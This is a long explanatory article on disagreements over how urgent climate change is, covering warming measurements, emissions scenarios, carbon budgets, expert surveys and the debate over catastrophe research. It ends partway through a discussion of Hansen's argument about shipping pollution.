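# Disagreement over the urgency of climate change and the reception of catastrophe forecasts

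## What is agreed about warming, and what "urgent" can mean

Climate change is the rise in the Earth's average surface temperature since people began to burn coal, oil and gas on a large scale, and the resulting changes in weather, ice and sea level. Almost all climate scientists agree that people are the cause. They disagree much more about how urgent the problem is, as do the economists, campaigners, journalists and politicians who argue about it in public.

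Broadly, there are four camps. One holds that warming is dangerous but that there is still time to limit it. Another thinks that researchers and governments pay too little attention to the worst outcomes. Some writers believe it is already too late to prevent disaster, while their opposites believe that the danger is real but that scientists and the media exaggerate it. The arguments between these camps mostly start from the same measurements. (Some people reject the human cause of warming outright, but that is a separate dispute.)

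### Warming so far

Scientists measure warming against the average temperature of 1850–1900, which stands in for the climate before heavy industry. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) estimates observed warming for the decade 2016–2025 at 1.26°C (range 1.13 to 1.36) and human-caused warming at 1.24°C (range 1.0 to 1.5). Its methods follow those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses published climate research.

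The top of the range for human-caused warming is higher than the warming that thermometers recorded. This is possible because natural influences can cool the planet as well as warm it. Katharine Hayhoe, an atmospheric scientist at Texas Tech University, told the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) in an interview, *Climate crisis or climate progress?* (2026), that the planet should be cooling right now based on natural factors alone.

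Human-caused warming reached 1.37°C in 2025 and is growing by about 0.27°C per decade. The year 2026 has been hotter still. January to September averaged about 1.47°C above the baseline, according to the *State of the Climate Update for COP31* (2026) from the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN's weather agency. That period came before the peak of a very strong El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific that releases heat from the ocean into the air. Xinhua's *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026) gives 1.75°C for October, based on data from Copernicus, the EU's climate monitoring service. November reached 2.05°C in the Copernicus data, the first month above 2°C in a record that starts in 1940.

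The Korea Herald's headline *World crosses 2C warming threshold in November* (2026) is accurate about the month, but readers could easily and wrongly conclude that the world has broken the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty in which governments promised to hold warming well below 2°C and to try for 1.5°C. *The first month above 2C*, by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather (2026), explains that the treaty's limits refer to long-term warming, which the IPCC measures as a 20-year average. By that measure, warming is now 1.4 to 1.5°C. The rest of November's heat was a spike of about 0.6°C above the trend, somewhat larger than the 0.35 to 0.45°C spikes of earlier big El Niños. Other datasets can differ from the one behind the November figure by as much as 0.1°C, so some may not show a month above 2°C.

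The month is still evidence about the trend. The first month above 1°C was March 1990, and the 20-year average reached 1°C in 2011. Hausfather calculates that the average will pass 2°C between 2043 and 2047 if recent rates continue. He also puts 2026 level with 2024, the warmest year so far, at around 1.6°C. As recently as early November, Copernicus gave 2026 only about a 20% chance of matching 2024.

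### From emissions to harm

People emit greenhouse gases, for example from power stations. The gases build up in the air and warm the planet, and the warming does harm, such as deaths in heatwaves. Each step has its own uncertainty.

Forster and colleagues estimate that global greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 were 56.8 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent, give or take 5.5 billion. This unit converts methane and other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect over a century. Scientists know carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry to within about 8%, but their estimate for cleared forests and other changes in land use could be off by 70%. Some of the disagreement comes from differences in accounting. National governments' own inventories for 2023 add up to 10.6 billion tonnes less than the scientists' total, mainly because governments subtract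 the carbon absorbed by the extra growth of managed forests in carbon-rich air.

The bigger unknown about future warming is what people will do. To account for this, climate modellers run their models on scenarios, which are assumed paths of future emissions. The newest set, published in 2026 for the next IPCC assessment, has seven. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran all of them through one simple climate model and got central estimates of warming by 2100 from 1.6°C on the lowest path to 3.3°C on the highest.

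The air contained 425.6 parts per million of carbon dioxide in 2025, with an error of 0.4, compared with about 280 before industrialisation. The share of future emissions that will stay in the air is less certain. Land and oceans currently absorb roughly half of the carbon dioxide that people emit, but they may absorb less or start to release more as the planet warms. Forster and colleagues cite an estimate that wetlands released 6 to 7 million tonnes more methane a year in the 2010s than in the previous decade, mostly because of warming. Earlier generations of climate models largely left out uncertainty about the carbon cycle because every modelling group had to use the same carbon dioxide concentrations. In the new round, models that can simulate the carbon cycle will calculate the concentrations themselves, so their results will include this uncertainty.

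Scientists measure how strongly the planet responds to carbon dioxide by climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of the gas. The central estimate is 3°C, but the 5–95% range in Hausfather's model is 2.0 to 5.1°C. Sulphate and similar particles in air pollution cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Cleaner air has removed some of that cooling, which is one reason for the current high rate of warming.

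The last link, from warming to harm, is the loosest, because harm also depends on who is exposed and how well they can cope. When the scenario designers built their highest path, they had two imagined worlds with similar emissions. One was rich and reliant on fossil fuels, and the other was divided and poorly placed to adapt. They chose the divided world as the better guide to high-end risk because roughly the same warming would hurt its people more.

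Even for disasters that have already happened, the link to warming is hard to quantify. The South Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *'전례 없는' '극단' '최악' '가중'…기후변화 대응 의지 있나*, lists tolls from WMO's update for 2026: a preliminary figure of 30,000 or more excess deaths from heat, drought and fire in Europe, and over 1,300 deaths after a Himalayan glacier collapse set off floods in August. Working out how many of these deaths would have happened in a cooler climate requires a separate estimate, which leaves more room for disagreement.

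### Where current policies lead, and why that isn't a forecast

One of the seven scenarios, which its designers call "medium", assumes that governments keep the climate policies in force in 2025, without strengthening or repealing any, and don't deliver on pledges that have no law behind them. Hausfather ran this scenario through 841 versions of his model, which respond to emissions somewhat differently but all fit the historical record. The middle result was 2.9°C of warming by 2100, and 90% of the results fell between 2.2 and 3.9°C. The long-term average passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110.

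UNEP's estimate for current policies is close to this, at 2.8°C, and falls to 2.6°C if countries carry out their pledges, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026).

The 2.9°C figure describes what would happen if governments didn't tighten their laws, though many people read it as a prediction. The scenario's designers write that the medium path "should not be considered as a 'most likely' scenario". If governments tighten their laws in 2030 and warming stops at 2.2°C, the scenario will not have been wrong. By contrast, WMO forecasts an 86% chance that at least one year between 2026 and 2030 will be warmer than 2024, and by early 2031 anyone will be able to check whether one was.

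The same goes for the probabilities that come with it. On the medium path there is about a 3% chance of reaching 4°C by 2100, and a 25% chance by 2150. On the high path, where governments roll back existing policy, the chance by 2150 is about 60%. All of these are chances *given* the path. To get the overall chance of 4°C, one would have to multiply each by the probability of the path itself and add up the results:

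P(4°C) = Σ P(path) × P(4°C given that path)

The scientists estimate the chance of 4°C on each emissions path but decline to say how likely each path is. Suppose, for simplicity, that only two paths were possible, a medium one with a 25% chance of 4°C by 2150 and a high one, following a rollback, with a 60% chance. Someone who thinks a rollback has a 10% chance would put the overall odds of 4°C at 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 60%, or 28.5%. Someone who thinks a rollback is as likely as not would say 42.5%, even though the two agree on all of the climate science.

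Much of the long dispute over RCP8.5, an extreme older scenario whose successor the designers dropped in 2026, comes from treating a scenario as a forecast. A scenario describes what would happen under certain conditions, so if those conditions never come about, it isn't a failed forecast of catastrophe.

### Four questions inside "how urgent is it?"

A problem is urgent to the extent that delaying action makes the outcome worse. Every five years of emissions at today's level adds around 0.1°C to peak warming, according to UNEP's latest assessment, as reported in Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. Judging whether 0.1°C is a lot requires taking a view on several other questions, and people who argue about urgency often switch between these questions without noticing.

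The most scientific question in the dispute is how much warming is likely, but the answer also depends on predictions about politics. Hausfather thinks governments will probably keep strengthening their climate policies, as they have for two decades, but notes that they can also weaken them, as the United States has under Donald Trump.

Two people can both expect 3°C of warming and disagree about how bad it would be. One may expect an expensive nuisance that richer societies will mostly manage, while the other expects crop failures and collapsing states. The word "catastrophe" adds to the confusion, because some writers use it to mean mass death or the breakdown of societies, and others use it for the loss of coral reefs or a very costly storm season.

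**How much weight should unlikely disasters get?** Suppose the 3% chance of 4°C by 2100 is right, and the other, milder outcomes would do 1 unit of harm. (The harm figures here are invented.) If 4°C were three times as bad, it would add 0.03 × 3 = 0.09 units, less than a tenth of the expected total. If it were fifty times as bad, it would add 1.5 units, more than all the other outcomes combined. So the answer depends heavily on how bad the extreme would be, where the evidence is thinnest. It also depends on values. Some people want extra insurance against harm that can't be undone, and would pay more for it than this arithmetic suggests. Others distrust any argument that multiplies a small probability by a huge and speculative loss.

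People who agree about the climate can still disagree about what to tell the public, because that is a question of persuasion and honesty. Hayhoe and Hausfather, for example, both accept that people are heating the planet, and both say that projected warming for this century is now more than a degree lower than in older scenarios. Hayhoe thinks constant bad news leaves people feeling helpless, so she presents the drop as an achievement of climate action that more action can repeat. Hausfather attributes only about 0.7°C of the roughly 1.7°C gap between the old top scenario and the current-policy path to real progress in cutting emissions. He attributes the rest to the old scenario never having been very likely.

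The two scientists were not answering each other, and Hayhoe insists that nobody should sugarcoat reality. Still, their accounts would leave an audience with quite different ideas of how much climate policy has accomplished.

Organisations divide in the same way. UNEP now regards a breach of 1.5°C as inevitable. Its head, Inger Andersen, said that the goal remains but that the world must now approach it "from above", Argus Media reported. Climate Analytics, a research institute, accepts that the breach is coming, but complained in *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026) that UNEP had described the problem at length and said little about phasing out fossil fuels.

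### Doomism and alarmism

"Doomism", a common term of abuse in these arguments, means the belief that it is too late to prevent climate catastrophe or usefully reduce it. Climate scientists and campaigners mostly use the word about people who share their concern but have given up hope. Hayhoe describes this belief in the UNEP interview without using the word. She says "We can't fix this" is a common misconception that some climate advocates are now falling for.

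Expecting bad news does not by itself make someone a doomist. UNEP calls the breach of 1.5°C unavoidable but, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), still sees "ample opportunity to accelerate action". On its lowest path, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century and then falls.

Alarmism means issuing warnings stronger than the evidence supports. People who think the danger is exaggerated use the word about scientists, campaigners and journalists, and hardly anyone uses it about themselves. Whether a particular statement is alarmist can be checked against the evidence. Saying that current policies will bring 4°C of warming by 2100 goes well beyond the evidence, but saying that they carry a 3% chance of it does not. Critics often call both statements alarmist, and their objection to the second is about how much attention a 3% chance deserves.

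## The view that warming is urgent and can still be limited

Many of the climate scientists who speak most often in public hold this view. Michael Mann of the University of Pennsylvania sums it up as "urgency and agency", meaning that warming is already dangerous and people can still decide how far it goes. Hayhoe, Hausfather and Friederike Otto of Imperial College London hold versions of it. Otto's group, World Weather Attribution, estimates how much warming has raised the odds of particular heatwaves and floods. Jim Skea, a British energy researcher, has also argued for this view as chair of the IPCC.

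Days after his election in July 2023, Skea gave interviews to the German magazine *Der Spiegel* and the news agency DPA. He told *Der Spiegel* that people should not "despair and fall into a state of shock" if warming passed 1.5°C, and that the world wouldn't end, the broadcaster DW reported. In the longer version that Brussels Signal (2023) printed, he added that the world would be more dangerous, with social tensions, but that this would not threaten humanity's existence. He told DPA that constantly telling people they are doomed to extinction paralyses them.

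The Global Warming Policy Foundation, a British group critical of climate policy, welcomed this as a rebuke to "climate hype and alarm", in a statement that Heins reposted. An opinion piece on the left, Common Dreams' *Shock and Despair Are Logical Reactions to the Climate Emergency*, complained that Skea's call for balance would benefit the fossil fuel industry. (Mann and the vaccine scientist Peter Hotez bring much the same charge against doomists.)

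Skea hadn't said that 1.5°C was safe, or that the world was likely to stay below it. Axios' *UN climate panel chair* (2023) reports that within weeks he was calling the target "a big ask". His position makes sense if the danger grows gradually and doesn't jump at 1.5°C. There is a good physical reason to think so, at least for temperature.

### What one year of emissions adds

Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted. The IPCC's best estimate is 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which at that rate comes to about 1.1°C of warming.

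Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total carbon dioxide emissions, partly by luck. As carbon dioxide builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But the land and oceans also absorb a smaller share of each new tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air. Sanderson, Sandstad and colleagues (2026) explain in *Decomposition of the Zero Emissions Commitment* that these two effects roughly cancel.

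For 2026, the Global Carbon Project, a research network that tallies emissions every year, projects 43.3 billion tonnes from fossil fuels, cement and changes in land use. One year of emissions therefore adds:

43.3 ÷ 1,000 × 0.45°C ≈ 0.02°C

The ends of the IPCC range give 0.012 and 0.027°C of warming a year. A tenth of a degree takes about 220 billion tonnes of CO2, or five years of emissions at the current rate, which matches UNEP's figure. Human-caused warming is rising a bit faster than this, partly because of methane and other gases.

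One year's emissions warm the planet by two hundredths of a degree. That is too small to notice, but the warming lasts for centuries, and the next year's emissions add another two hundredths.

Scientists also work backwards from a temperature limit to get a carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit for an even chance of staying below that limit. *Global carbon budget* (2026), from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, gives 150 billion tonnes for 1.5°C, 510 billion for 1.7°C and 1,035 billion for 2°C. At the 2026 rate those budgets would last less than 4 years, 12 years and 24 years. Each extra tenth of a degree adds about 180 billion tonnes to the budget, or four years of emissions. That is less than the 220 billion above because the budgets must leave room for warming from other gases.

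### Why warming roughly stops at net zero

Net zero is the point at which people remove as much carbon dioxide from the air as they add. Many people believe that warming would inevitably continue for decades after that, and for a long time scientists encouraged this belief. As late as 2021, NASA still stated on a web page that warming would continue for at least several decades even if all emissions stopped (Hausfather, 2021, *Will global warming ‘stop’ as soon as net-zero emissions are reached?*).

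The confusion arose because many climate models had no carbon cycle until the mid-2000s, so researchers could not use them to simulate zero emissions. They instead held the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air constant, and found another 0.4 to 0.5°C of warming over the next few centuries as the oceans slowly heated up. But keeping the concentration constant would require people to continue emitting about 30% of what they do now, to replace the carbon dioxide that land and oceans absorb.

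If emissions stop, the oceans keep warming and draw less heat out of the air as they do, which warms the surface. Meanwhile, the land and oceans keep absorbing carbon dioxide, which cools the surface. Sanderson and colleagues estimated both effects by fitting a simple model to ten large climate models. Fifty years after emissions stop, the first effect has added 0.22°C on average and the second has removed 0.23°C.

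This is an average over models that disagree. In an earlier comparison of 18 models, the temperature change 50 years after emissions stopped ranged from 0.3°C of cooling to 0.3°C of warming. That experiment probably exaggerated the spread, because emissions in it kept growing until they abruptly stopped. *flat10MIP* (Sanderson, Brovkin and colleagues, 2025) held emissions at roughly today's level for a century before stopping them, and the temperature changes afterwards were about 30% smaller in both directions.

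Some scientists, notably James Hansen, think the oceans are delaying much more warming than the standard estimates allow. But according to Sanderson and colleagues, an assumption of this kind that adds about 0.5°C of eventual warming if the CO2 concentration stays constant adds only about 0.05°C in the 50 years after emissions stop, because the falling concentration offsets most of the difference.

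"Roughly stops" still needs some qualification:

- The temperature takes time to settle. In the model runs analysed in *Climate Stabilisation Under Net Zero CO2 Emissions*, the median was about 90 years.
- Carbon dioxide is not the only thing people emit. Ending the pollution that reflects sunlight would warm the planet, while ending methane emissions would cool it. Hausfather's estimate for stopping everything is 0.2°C of cooling over a century, give or take 0.5°C.
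- Sea level keeps rising for centuries. Some estimates put the rise that is already unavoidable at 80 cm or more.
- These results are for a world that stops emitting fairly soon. A world that first warmed by 3 or 4°C might thaw enough permafrost to keep warming afterwards.

The more ambitious goal of net zero for all greenhouse gases would lower the temperature rather than just hold it steady. Nathaniel Tarshish of Harvard and colleagues estimate that reaching this goal this century and maintaining it would reduce the temperature by at least 0.6°C over the following centuries, according to the Salata Institute's *Net zero could put global temperatures on a long, slow decline* (2026).

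### Why there is no last date

If warming follows the running total of emissions and stops when that total stops growing, the extra warming caused by delay is easy to work out. The table applies the IPCC's 0.45°C to some simple paths that start from the 2026 level, counting only carbon dioxide.

| Carbon dioxide emissions after 2026 | Further emissions (billion tonnes) | Further warming |
|---|---|---|
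| Fall in a straight line to zero by 2050 | 520 | 0.23°C |
| Fall in a straight line to zero by 2060 | 740 | 0.33°C |
| Stay level until 2036, then fall to zero by 2060 | 950 | 0.43°C |
| Stay level until 2046, then fall to zero by 2070 | 1,390 | 0.62°C |

The second and third paths reach net zero in the same year, but the third leads to 0.1°C more warming because its cuts start later. Politicians usually argue about the date of net zero, but that date alone doesn't determine the warming.

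Each decade of delay in cutting emissions adds about 0.2°C of warming. No row of the table marks a point where the next decade's cuts stop being worth making, and a longer table would not show one either. When the carbon budget for 1.5°C runs out in a few years, it will mean only that the next tonne counts towards 1.6°C. This is the main argument against doomism, and it also counts against campaigners who present 1.5°C as the edge of a cliff.

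The argument is about average temperature, though, and some parts of the climate may change less smoothly. The IPCC cannot rule out abrupt changes such as much faster melting in Antarctica or the dieback of forests, and it expects them to become more likely as the planet warms. If an ice sheet has a threshold, there may well be a last date for saving it. Cutting emissions would still make sense after that date, because other thresholds would lie ahead. Action would become pointless only if an abrupt change caused so much further warming that human emissions no longer made much difference.

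### What the specialists expect

Several surveys have asked climate specialists what they think people will do about warming, rather than what people could do, and the answers are much gloomier.

In 2024 the *Guardian* wrote to the 843 lead authors and review editors of IPCC reports since 2018 whom it could reach, and 380 (45%) answered, according to Table.Media's *Why many IPCC researchers stopped believing in the 1.5-degree target* (2024). Almost 80% expected at least 2.5°C of warming by 2100, and almost half expected at least 3°C (Carrington, *World's top climate scientists expect global heating to blast past 1.5C target*, 2024). Only 6% thought warming would be kept to 1.5°C. Among scientists under 50, 52% expected at least 3°C, compared with 38% of those over 50 (Plant Based News, *Hundreds Of Climate Scientists Predict Global Heating Of At Least 2.5C*).

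For *Perceptions of carbon dioxide emission reductions and future warming among climate experts* (2024), Wynes, Davis and colleagues contacted 909 IPCC authors in late 2022 and received 211 responses (23%). The median respondent expected 2.7°C of warming, and 86% expected more than 2°C. The median estimate of the chance of reaching 3°C was 50%.

Wynes and colleagues reweighted their sample to match all IPCC authors by gender, continent and field, and the averages barely changed. The mean year for net zero, for example, went from 2090 to 2088. But reweighting doesn't account for the scientists' mood. If anxious scientists are more likely to fill in a questionnaire about the future, especially one from a newspaper, both surveys will overstate pessimism. In the *Guardian* survey, this effect is limited. Even if every author who didn't respond expected less than 2.5°C, about 36% of the whole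 group would still expect 2.5°C or more.

I think a bigger problem is what the respondents are expert in.

Warming by 2100 depends largely on politics and energy markets, but many IPCC authors study other subjects, such as glaciers, crops or cities. Authors who work on cutting emissions put the chance of reaching 3°C at 40%, while those who work on the impacts of warming put it at 60%. The two groups' estimates of the most likely amount of warming didn't differ significantly.

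The answers are also inconsistent with each other. The median respondent expected net zero carbon dioxide in 2075. If emissions fell in a straight line from today's level to zero in that year, they would add about 0.5°C to the present 1.4°C, for a total of about 1.9°C. If they stayed level until 2050 and then fell to zero by 2075, the total would be about 2.1°C, or perhaps 2.3°C with other gases. For carbon dioxide alone to raise warming from 1.4°C to 2.7°C, the world would have to emit nearly 3,000 billion more tonnes, which would take almost 70 years at today's rate.

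Wynes and colleagues noticed the mismatch but could only guess at its cause. Respondents may believe that the climate will react more strongly than models suggest, or that governments will neglect methane. Some may not know how the date of reaching net zero affects warming. A question about reaching net zero may also invite more optimistic answers than one about maximum warming. Some respondents may have been repeating 2.7°C, the standard estimate for current policies at the time.

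In 2026 the investor network PRI published a forecast based on a survey of experts in the shift to clean energy. The experts had become more pessimistic after the 2024 elections and the change in US policy, but their views have since steadied. They expect net zero this century and warming of around 2°C. They roughly agree with the IPCC authors about net zero, and their warming estimate is closer to what the arithmetic gives.

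### Defending a target one expects to miss

Many scientists therefore defend limits that they expect the world to exceed, and some find this painful. Common Dreams reports that one respondent to the *Guardian* foresaw a "semi-dystopian future" for the global South, a much bleaker tone than Skea's.

People who expect high warming but say it can still be limited usually distinguish what is possible from what is likely. About a quarter of respondents to the *Guardian*'s survey thought that the world could still hold warming to 1.5°C, Daily Kos reported, though few expected it to. Nearly three-quarters blamed a lack of political will. Their pessimism is mostly about what governments will do, and they speak out partly in the hope of changing that.

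Cutting emissions also has value even if the world misses the target. If harm grows faster than temperature, each tenth of a degree matters more at higher temperatures. For example, if harm rose with the square of warming (an invented rule), going from 1.5 to 1.6°C would add 0.31 units of harm, and going from 2.7 to 2.8°C would add 0.55. On this view, someone who expects 2.7°C has more reason to act than someone who expects 1.5°C.

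Others who hold this view point to signs that the forecast is already improving. Total carbon dioxide emissions grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% in the decade before, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). CSIRO counts 40 economies that significantly cut their fossil emissions while growing between 2016 and 2025, up from 22 in the previous decade. Solar and wind power and electric vehicles now prevent about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

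The evidence for a turning point is still weak. Fossil emissions will probably fall by 0.4% in 2026, but largely because the Iran conflict and the closure of the strait of Hormuz cut oil use. Total emissions will probably set a record because of peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia. Glen Peters of the Norwegian climate institute CICERO, who works on the carbon budget, warned that a drop in one year "is not a peak unless it is driven by structural change".

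Some have stopped defending 1.5°C. Pierre Friedlingstein, who leads the Global Carbon Project's annual budget, said of the 2025 edition that staying below it was "no longer plausible", New Atlas reported. Those who still defend the target now mostly mean returning to 1.5°C after passing it, which requires removing huge amounts of carbon dioxide from the air. Reversing a tenth of a degree of warming would mean removing about 220 billion tonnes. The median IPCC author surveyed by Wynes and colleagues expected removals of 5 billion tonnes a year by 2050. At that rate, reversing a tenth of a degree would take 44 years, even if all other emissions had already stopped. Excluding tree planting and similar conventional methods, the carbon dioxide now removed each year offsets less than half an hour of fossil emissions.

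## The view that the worst outcomes get too little attention

Skea, Hausfather and most other scientists who speak in public concentrate on the likely range of warming. Another group thinks this leaves out the outcomes people should worry about most. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) asked whether warming could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction, and called the subject "dangerously underexplored". Luke Kemp was then at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and his ten co-authors include the well-known Earth system scientists Johan Rockström and Timothy Lenton.

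Kemp and his co-authors argue that when nobody can put reliable odds on the outcomes, it makes sense to compare policies partly by how badly each could turn out, and that this requires knowing what the worst cases look like. They do not claim that collapse or extinction is likely, and Kemp himself thinks extinction this century is highly unlikely.

Because writers use "catastrophe" loosely, the group proposed thresholds. They defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, and a loss of 10% as "global decimation". They admit that these numbers are partly arbitrary, and chose 10% because humanity has suffered losses on that scale before.

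"Climate Endgame" defines "extreme climate change" as warming of 3°C or more by 2100. Hausfather's middle result for current policies was 2.9°C, so nearly half of his model runs would count as extreme. Mass death at that temperature, by contrast, is unlikely, or at least its likelihood is unknown.

The group gives four reasons to think it possible:

- Changes in climate contributed to the collapse of some past societies and played a part in all five of the great mass extinctions.
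- Warming could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics.
- Food shortages, lost land and financial losses could hit many countries at once and spread between them, as the banking crisis of 2007–2008 did.
- A hotter world might be unable to recover from a separate disaster, such as a nuclear war.

The strength of the evidence varies a lot. Crop failure has some of the firmest numbers. The chance in any one year that the four largest maize-growing regions lose more than 10% of their output rises from 7% at 2°C of warming to 86% at 4°C. The historical argument is weaker, and the group warns against drawing simple lessons from ancient societies. Modern trade can bring food to a region whose harvest fails, though it can also spread a shock. The group's most striking figure is that 2 billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by 2070, compared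 with 30 million today, but this assumes both high emissions and rapid population growth.

The 2022 paper "Climate Endgame" proposes research on long-term climate extremes, the ways warming could cause mass death, and the weak points of societies, with the results combined in "integrated catastrophe assessments". Much of this work would involve tracing chains of events, such as a cyclone knocking out a city's electricity and a heatwave arriving before engineers can restore it. The paper also calls for an IPCC special report on catastrophic climate change, a subject that none of the panel's fourteen special reports had covered.

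### Do researchers neglect catastrophe?

Part of the evidence for neglect comes from counting how often IPCC reports mention particular temperatures. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) compared these counts with an estimate of how likely each temperature would be if carbon dioxide reached 700 parts per million. Warming of 3°C or more had about a two-thirds probability but accounted for just over 10% of the mentions. *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures* (Jehn, Kemp and colleagues, 2022) found that only 14% of the temperatures mentioned in the IPCC's latest assessment were above 2°C.

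Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022) reached the opposite conclusion in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*. They counted mentions of emissions scenarios in the IPCC's reports on climate impacts, and about half were of RCP8.5 or its successor, the highest scenarios, which they consider implausible. They argued that extreme futures already dominate the research, and that studying them more would crowd out work on more likely ones.

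Both counts can be right, because a chart of falling fish catches under RCP8.5 can describe a world more than 4°C warmer without stating the temperature. A search for temperatures would then miss it. A commenter raised this objection under the forum version of *Betting on the best case* and posted many charts from the IPCC. The authors replied that each scenario covers a wide range of temperatures, and that they had searched whole reports, not just the chapters on impacts. They also conceded that newer estimates would shrink the gap. Many of the mentions of 1.5°C and 2°C probably appear simply because governments chose those targets.

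*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that using a high-emissions scenario is not the same as studying catastrophe. A researcher can put RCP8.5 into a crop model and report a fall in yields without asking whether people would starve, migrate or fight. Catastrophe could also happen at lower warming if societies were fragile enough.

This is a good point, but it also weakens the group's own temperature counts, which measure attention to high warming rather than to catastrophe. The group also cites better evidence, a review of 2,143 papers on health and climate change, of which only 189 (9%) had a dedicated discussion of more extreme effects or of wider crises such as famine and conflict.

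The critics also pointed out that studies project losses of about 2 to 15% of world output in 2100 for warming of 2.1 to 3.5°C, while income per person more than doubles in most countries even in a pessimistic scenario. If income doubles and then falls by 15%, people are still 1.7 times as rich as today. But this calculation assumes that growth continues, and a collapse would interrupt that growth. The best-known economic model of climate change, William Nordhaus's DICE, cannot produce a permanent collapse, because its users enter rising productivity as an input.

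Few researchers study how warming could lead to mass death or collapse, as Kemp's group says, though many already study high warming, as the critics say. The critics are also right that catastrophe already gets attention in public discussion. Use of the phrase "climate catastrophe" doubled in American news outlets and tripled in British ones between 2020 and 2021, according to figures Kemp later cited.

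### A 5% chance, or one in ten billion?

To show how risks add up, Kemp's group listed five layers where things could go wrong: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and how people react. Suppose each layer has a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the layers are independent. The chance that at least one fails is then:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

In *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?*, Pielke (2022) called this a simple mathematical mistake. He multiplied the five 1% risks together and got one in ten billion.

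Pielke's sum is correct if a catastrophe requires all five layers to fail, and the group's is correct if any one failure is enough. Reality is probably in between. High emissions do no harm unless the planet warms in response, so one failure is not always enough. But moderate warming could still be disastrous for a world that was already collapsing, so not all five layers have to fail.

Both figures also depend on the layers being independent, though the group acknowledges that they are linked. If bad outcomes tend to occur together, the group's figure falls and Pielke's rises, and if all five layers always failed together, both would be 1%. The 1% assigned to each layer is invented, so the 5% is not an estimate of the real risk.

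Pielke also accused the group of using an outdated range for current warming trends, 2.1 to 3.9°C by 2100, when a newer analysis put the top at 2.9°C. But the two figures aren't comparable, because 3.9°C is the top of a 90% range that allows for uncertainty about the climate, while 2.9°C is the top of a range of middle estimates. In 2026, Hausfather calculated a 90% range of 2.2 to 3.9°C for current policies, almost the same as the one Pielke rejected.

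### Whether imagining the worst is dangerous

Burgess and colleagues also objected that fear of catastrophe can itself do harm. They blamed inaccurate forecasts of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s for contributing to forced sterilisation and to China's one-child policy. The group replied that democracies need honest information about risks, and that models of "nuclear winter", the cold and darkness that might follow a nuclear war, had strengthened campaigns for disarmament. Pielke quoted a historian who found that the Reagan White House instead used nuclear winter to justify its arms build-up.

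Bhowmik, McCaffrey and Rooney Varga (2022) agreed about the danger but worried, in *From Climate Endgame to Climate Long Game*, that the agenda would make climate change look unsolvable. They preferred to give communities of roughly 10,000 to a million people the tools to cut emissions and prepare. Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answered in *Reply to Bhowmik et al* that democratic action and the study of extremes do not conflict.

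Davidson and Kemp give the fullest defence of this view in *Climate catastrophe* (2023). They separate doomists from "risk realists", who think catastrophe is possible and that people should try to prevent it. Critics often treat the two as one group, but doomists want to prepare for life after a collapse, while risk realists want to cut emissions and reduce the odds of one.

Davidson and Kemp describe three ways of imagining disaster. Analysts estimate what might happen, activists use the prospect of disaster to demand action, and novelists describe what it would be like. Each can correct the others. In Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, a heatwave that kills millions in India leads to terrorism, new UN bodies and attempts to cool the planet artificially. Economic models usually leave out reactions like these because they are hard to express in equations. Scientists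 can also point out when activists have overstated the odds.

The two writers accept that talk of emergencies can tempt governments to seize powers, which is close to what Burgess and colleagues feared. Their treatment of the doomists is less convincing. They think doomists are useful for countering false optimism, and suggest that doomists could say openly that they are only acting *as if* collapse were certain, but most readers would probably miss the "as if".

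### Hansen's case that the climate is more sensitive

Kemp's group worries mostly about what climate change could do to societies. James Hansen, who ran NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies for three decades, thinks mainstream scientists have also got the physics wrong in ways that make climate change look less serious than it is.

*Global Warming Has Accelerated* (Hansen, Kharecha and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the planet has warmed more than 50% faster since 2010 than the 0.18°C per decade of 1970–2010. It attributes the acceleration to cleaner air, because sulphate pollution cools the planet, partly by making clouds brighter. In 2020 the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, sharply cut the sulphur allowed in ship fuel. Global temperature later jumped by more than 0.4°C in two years. The paper attributes about half of that rise to the weak El Niño of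 2023–24 and most of the rest to the cut in ship sulphur.

The dispute about ships is over how much sunlight their exhaust used to reflect. Modelling studies estimate that the new shipping rules add 0.07 to 0.15 watts per square metre, averaged over the globe. Doubling carbon dioxide adds roughly 4 watts and, on the standard estimate, eventually causes 3°C of warming. At that rate, 0.12 watts would add about 0.1°C, and only after a long time. Hansen's explanation requires nearly 0.2°C within a few years, so he has to argue that the models badly underestimate how much particles brighten clouds over clean ocean.

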